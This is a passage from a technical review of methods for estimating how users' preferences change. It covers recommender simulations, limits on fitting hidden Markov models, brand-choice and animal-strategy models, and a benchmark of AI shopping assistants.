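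They then gave the network a choice model with incorrect sensitivities around the circle. The network's estimates stayed close to the benchmark when the errors were moderate and got worse when the errors were larger. But this tested only one kind of mistake. The simulated users never overlooked an item, formed a habit or left without choosing anything.

A harder test was to evaluate recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which optimises for long-term results. One recommender maximised engagement alone. The other, which they call penalised, also had to choose items that users would have valued under their original preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with the representative mix. The table compares the true scores over ten steps with the network's estimates:

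| Value of the chosen items under | Unpenalised: true | Unpenalised: estimated | Penalised: true | Penalised: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Preferences under the representative mix | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but overestimated the total for the unpenalised one, giving 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. The most serious error is in the third row. Users would have disliked what they chose if they had developed their preferences under the representative mix, but the network estimated that they would have liked it. It therefore underestimated how far the recommender had shifted their preferences. One likely reason is that the training data contained few long runs of slates pushing in one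 direction, which are how a recommender produces large shifts.

Carroll and colleagues also trained both kinds of recommender entirely on users simulated by the network. The penalised one had a true total of 15.52, nearly as good as when it trained on the "real" simulated users, while the unpenalised one had only 3.36. The network's estimate was again higher for the penalised version. However, its estimates put the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order, with 15.15 for the one trained on the network's simulations and 14.87 for the one trained on "real" users, which was truly better. In this simulation, the method could identify a recommender that changed people drastically, but could not choose correctly between two similar ones.

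### Can prediction error expose a wrong choice model?

Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model from the data as well, using the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way to fit hidden Markov models that estimates the choice and transition probabilities together. They rejected this approach because they expect real preferences to change in non-linear ways, which they believe the algorithm can't represent, and because the analyst must know the size of the hidden state. The second reason is stronger, since a hidden Markov model with enough states can approximate many non-linear processes.

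One paper suggests improving the assumed choice model by checking how well it predicts new clicks. In the paper's simulation, a more accurate choice model predicted clicks better. But this check can miss large mistakes in the choice model, because a flexible network can compensate for them.

Suppose Ana follows the two-state example, opening sport 90% of the time in state A and 30% in state B. However long her log, the chance that she opens sport next, given her past clicks, is always between 36% and 82%. Now suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that she always opens sport in state A and never in state B. Under this assumption, a network can still match the true chance of sport after every history by giving state A that same probability. Its prediction error would be as low as with the correct choice model, but its estimates of her preference would be wrong. For example, when the chance of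 sport is 60%, the network would give state A a probability of 60%, while the true probability is 50%.

Varying the menu makes this mistake easier to detect. Suppose the app sometimes offers weather in place of news, and the analyst correctly assumes that Ana then opens sport 90% of the time in state A and 60% in state B. When she is equally likely to be in either state, she opens sport 60% of the time against news and 75% against weather. To predict both rates, the network would have to give state A a probability of 60% when the menu includes news and 50% when it includes weather. It can't, because it produces its estimate before it receives the menu. The slates in Carroll and colleagues' data varied widely, which may be why prediction error was so informative there. But varied menus wouldn't expose an unrecorded context such as Ana's train.

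Models that make different predictions can still be hard to tell apart. The two-click habit and the two-state model have opposite implications for whether clicks change what Ana wants, and their predictions differ once the analyst uses three past clicks. A common measure of prediction error is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened. If Ana has hidden states, the log loss is about 0.608 for the two-state model and 0.613 for the habit. An analyst would need around 1,600 test clicks for this difference to reach two standard errors, and a habit with a longer memory would make the difference even smaller.

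Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several estimates of a user's preferences can imply the same choices. They attribute the absence of this problem in their experiments to the network's output format, a mixture of a few bell-shaped curves around the circle. They could confirm that the problem was absent only because they knew the true preferences. For real users, the shape of the distribution would be another assumption.

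### Why estimates fail before identifiability does

An identifiable model can still be practically impossible to recover. In the two-state example, the analyst relies on the covariance between clicks two weeks apart,

$$C_2 = \pi_A\,\pi_B\,g^2\lambda^2,$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of time in each state, $g$ is the difference between the two chances of opening sport, and $\lambda$ is the persistence of the states, as before. As the states become more alike or less persistent, $C_2$ shrinks quickly but its sampling error hardly changes.

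The table gives the approximate number of users, with three clicks each, needed to estimate $C_2$ with a standard error of 10% of its value. Users spend half their time in each state and share the same transition rule.

| Chance of sport in A and B | $\lambda$ | $C_2$ | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.8 | 0.0576 | 1,700 |
| 90% and 30% | 0.4 | 0.0144 | 28,000 |
| 90% and 30% | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 7.1 million |
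| 65% and 55% | 0.8 | 0.0016 | 2.3 million |

All four models are identifiable from three clicks. But with 10,000 users, the standard error of $C_2$ in the third row would be about 0.0024, nearly three times the true value, so the estimate would be negative about 35% of the time. The formula $d_Ad_B = -C_1^2/C_2$ would then give a positive product, meaning that both states' chances of sport are on the same side of their average, which is impossible.

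A better method can't avoid this problem. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, proved how fast any method can learn a two-state model in the worst case. Let $n$ be the length of the log, $\delta$ a lower limit on the chance of leaving each state, $\epsilon$ a lower limit on the size of $\lambda$, and $\zeta$ a lower limit on the distance between the two choice distributions. Up to constant factors, the smallest achievable errors are

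$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\delta^2\epsilon^4\zeta^4}} \quad\text{for the choice probabilities,}\qquad \frac{\max(\delta,\epsilon\zeta)}{\sqrt{n\,\delta^2\epsilon^4\zeta^6}} \quad\text{for the transition probabilities.}$$

Halving either $\epsilon$ or $\zeta$ therefore multiplies the data needed to learn the choice probabilities equally well by 16. Halving $\delta$, which allows one state to be rarer, multiplies it by four. For the transition probabilities, halving the distance between the states multiplies the data needed by 64 when $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon\zeta$, because the analyst needs the third moment to work out how much time Ana spends in each state, and that moment shrinks with the cube of the distance.

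These results are consistent with the more encouraging ones for models well away from the limit. De Castro and colleagues proved that the squared error in the transition matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations, once $N$ is large enough. Near the limit, a hundred times as much data still cuts the error by a factor of about ten, but the error starts out so large that this may not help much.

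Earlier experiments found that the EM algorithm, the general method behind Baum–Welch, performs poorly when the states are nearly alike. Abraham and colleagues argue that this is mainly due to too little information in the data rather than a flaw in the algorithm.

The theorem assumes that the process does not stay in both states for a very long time, so it doesn't cover people whose tastes change only every few years.

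Richer observations, such as reading times, can separate the states better than clicks. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2023) show in *Frontiers to the learning of nonparametric hidden Markov models* that the transition probabilities can be estimated at the same rate even if the analyst assumes no formula for how such observations are distributed. But the analyst must summarise the data in a way that distinguishes the states. Suppose Ana reads for one or nine minutes in state A and for four or six minutes in state B, with equal chances in each state. If the analyst records only whether she read for more than five minutes, the states look identical. When the states produce very similar observations, the analyst has to learn a good summary from the same data.

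### When the simulator is the fitted model

Many recovery tests generate data from the same model that the researchers then fit. The simulation by El Zarwi and colleagues was one example. Dew and Fan (2021), in *A Gaussian Process Model of Cross-Category Dynamics in Brand Choice*, provide another from marketing. They model each customer's taste for brands and sensitivity to prices as smooth curves over time:

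$$\beta_{ik}(t) = \alpha_k + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\omega_{ikl}\,u_l(t).$$

Here $\beta_{ik}(t)$ is customer $i$'s taste or sensitivity of type $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is its average in the population. All customers share the curves $u_l(t)$, but each has their own weights $\omega_{ikl}$, so one customer's price sensitivity might rise with a curve while another's falls. This is more flexible than assuming that everyone's tastes move in parallel.

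Dew and Fan simulated 100 customers choosing among six brands in each of five product categories. Each customer chose 20 times in each of ten periods. The model recovered the common curves closely, except for their signs, which it can't determine because reversing the signs of a curve and all its weights leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The estimates of individual customers' curves also followed the true curves but were much less certain, because all customers' choices help estimate the common curves, while each customer's weights are estimated mostly from their own choices.

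This test shows that the model can recover individual tastes from a realistic amount of data when those tastes follow a few smooth, common curves. It doesn't show how well the model would do if a customer's taste jumped suddenly or if buying a brand created a habit.

The real data were also sparser in some categories. Dew and Fan applied the model to 141 households' grocery purchases over 48 quarters, keeping only customers who bought regularly. These customers averaged about 15 purchases a quarter across six categories, but little more than one of paper towels. The model can use soda purchases to improve its estimates for paper towels, but only if tastes in the two categories are related as the model assumes.

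Dew and Fan chose the number of common curves by comparing predictions of purchases they had held back, and four curves predicted best. One of the four changed suddenly around the start of the Great Recession. They note that price sensitivity can change because of a person's budget as well as their tastes. A simulation in which only tastes change can't show whether the model would distinguish a change in budget from a change in tastes.

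### Switching strategies in animals

Neuroscientists use a related model to study how animals switch between ways of making decisions. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes it as a hidden Markov model in which each state has its own decision rule, which weights what the animal senses and other influences, such as recent choices and rewards. Ashwood and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue that mice alternate between an engaged strategy and strategies biased towards one side.

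An experimenter controls what a laboratory animal is offered, so the menu is much less of a problem than in a news app. But the animal's true state is still hidden, and researchers often have to judge a model by how well it reproduces behaviour. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, monkeys decided whether to pursue or reject a series of opportunities, and often made the same decision several times in a row. Data simulated from a fitted two-state model had similar runs, including runs of five or more, whereas data from a model with only one decision rule did not. This is good evidence against the simpler model, but it doesn't test whether the two-state model recovers the monkeys' true states. A habit with a long enough memory could also produce the runs.

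In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, researchers chose the number of hidden states in their model of mouse choices by fitting it to about 80% of the sessions and testing its predictions on the rest, repeating this five times. The model also included the mouse's previous choice, so it allowed for a short habit. Better predictions can justify adding a state, but they don't show whether the state is a strategy, a mood or the effect of a longer habit.

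### Breaking one assumption at a time

A more informative approach is to break the model's assumptions deliberately and measure the damage. Wang and colleagues did this for their 2026 recommender, whose theory requires observed context to vary enough and preferences to follow a polynomial rule. They repeated each comparison with ten random seeds. Lower errors are better in this table, and a higher share of variation explained is better:

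| Comparison | Measure | Assumption holds | Assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or shuffled context | Error in the environment's average | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Real or constant context | Error in the environment's average | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Enough or too little independent variation | Share of variation in hidden variables explained | 45% | 36% |
| Polynomial or linear rule | Error in the preference rule | 0.53 | 3.12 |
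| Polynomial rule or no links between preferences | Error in the preference rule | 0.53 | 4.83 |

The first column shows results when the fitted model had the assumptions its theory requires. Breaking them made recovery worse every time, as the theory predicts. In the third row, the model explained less than half the variation in the hidden variables even when the context varied enough, and not much less when it didn't. Whether the context varies enough determines what unlimited data could reveal, but here it made only a modest difference to what the model recovered. An analyst with real users couldn't see either percentage, and so might not notice that the model had failed.

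Wang and colleagues also compared their method with three others on simulated systems of two to seven hidden variables. Their method recovered the variables best on average, especially when the simulated relationships were polynomial, a form the method models explicitly. Every method did worse as the number of variables grew. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to separate many tastes, since each additional taste requires the context to vary in more independent ways.

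Another test used data drawn from four distributions that weren't normal. A model with the right type of distribution always fitted better than one that assumed a normal distribution. Prediction error can therefore help to choose the type, at least when the right one is among the candidates.

On real recommendation data, removing either of the model's two main restrictions made its rankings less accurate. This is a reason to use the restrictions for prediction, but it doesn't show that they are true. A false restriction can improve predictions by preventing a model from fitting noise, and Wang and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain why removing the polynomial rule reduced accuracy most on their smallest dataset. None of these tests followed one person's preferences over time.

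### Assistants and simulated shoppers

Some newer tests use conversations with AI assistants. In the 2026 benchmark by Saracay and colleagues, the simulator records after each turn which product features the shopper has formed a preference about. Shoppers start with preferences about roughly four of the 37 or so features that matter for clothing, on average, and about two of 88 for films. The assistant has up to five turns to help the shopper form more preferences, and then recommends five items.

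The benchmark measures whether the shopper ends up with the right item, not whether the assistant recovered the shopper's preferences. An assistant could succeed by luck, or it could understand the shopper but fail because it described an item badly. Saracay and colleagues found that assistants failed mainly because they described items poorly or didn't help shoppers develop enough preferences to recognise the right item.

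The simulated shoppers are also simpler than real people. They can form a preference from a single example or explanation, and they never forget it or change their minds. Preferences that could reverse would probably be harder for assistants to track.

The same simulator could also test recovery directly. After each turn, the assistant would estimate which preferences the shopper had formed, and the researchers would compare that estimate with the simulator's record. They could also have some shoppers change their ideal item halfway through while others only learned more about their original one, and see whether the assistant could tell the two groups apart. An assistant built around the simulator's rules would have an advantage, so the test would be more convincing if the researchers also changed those rules without giving the assistant the new ones.
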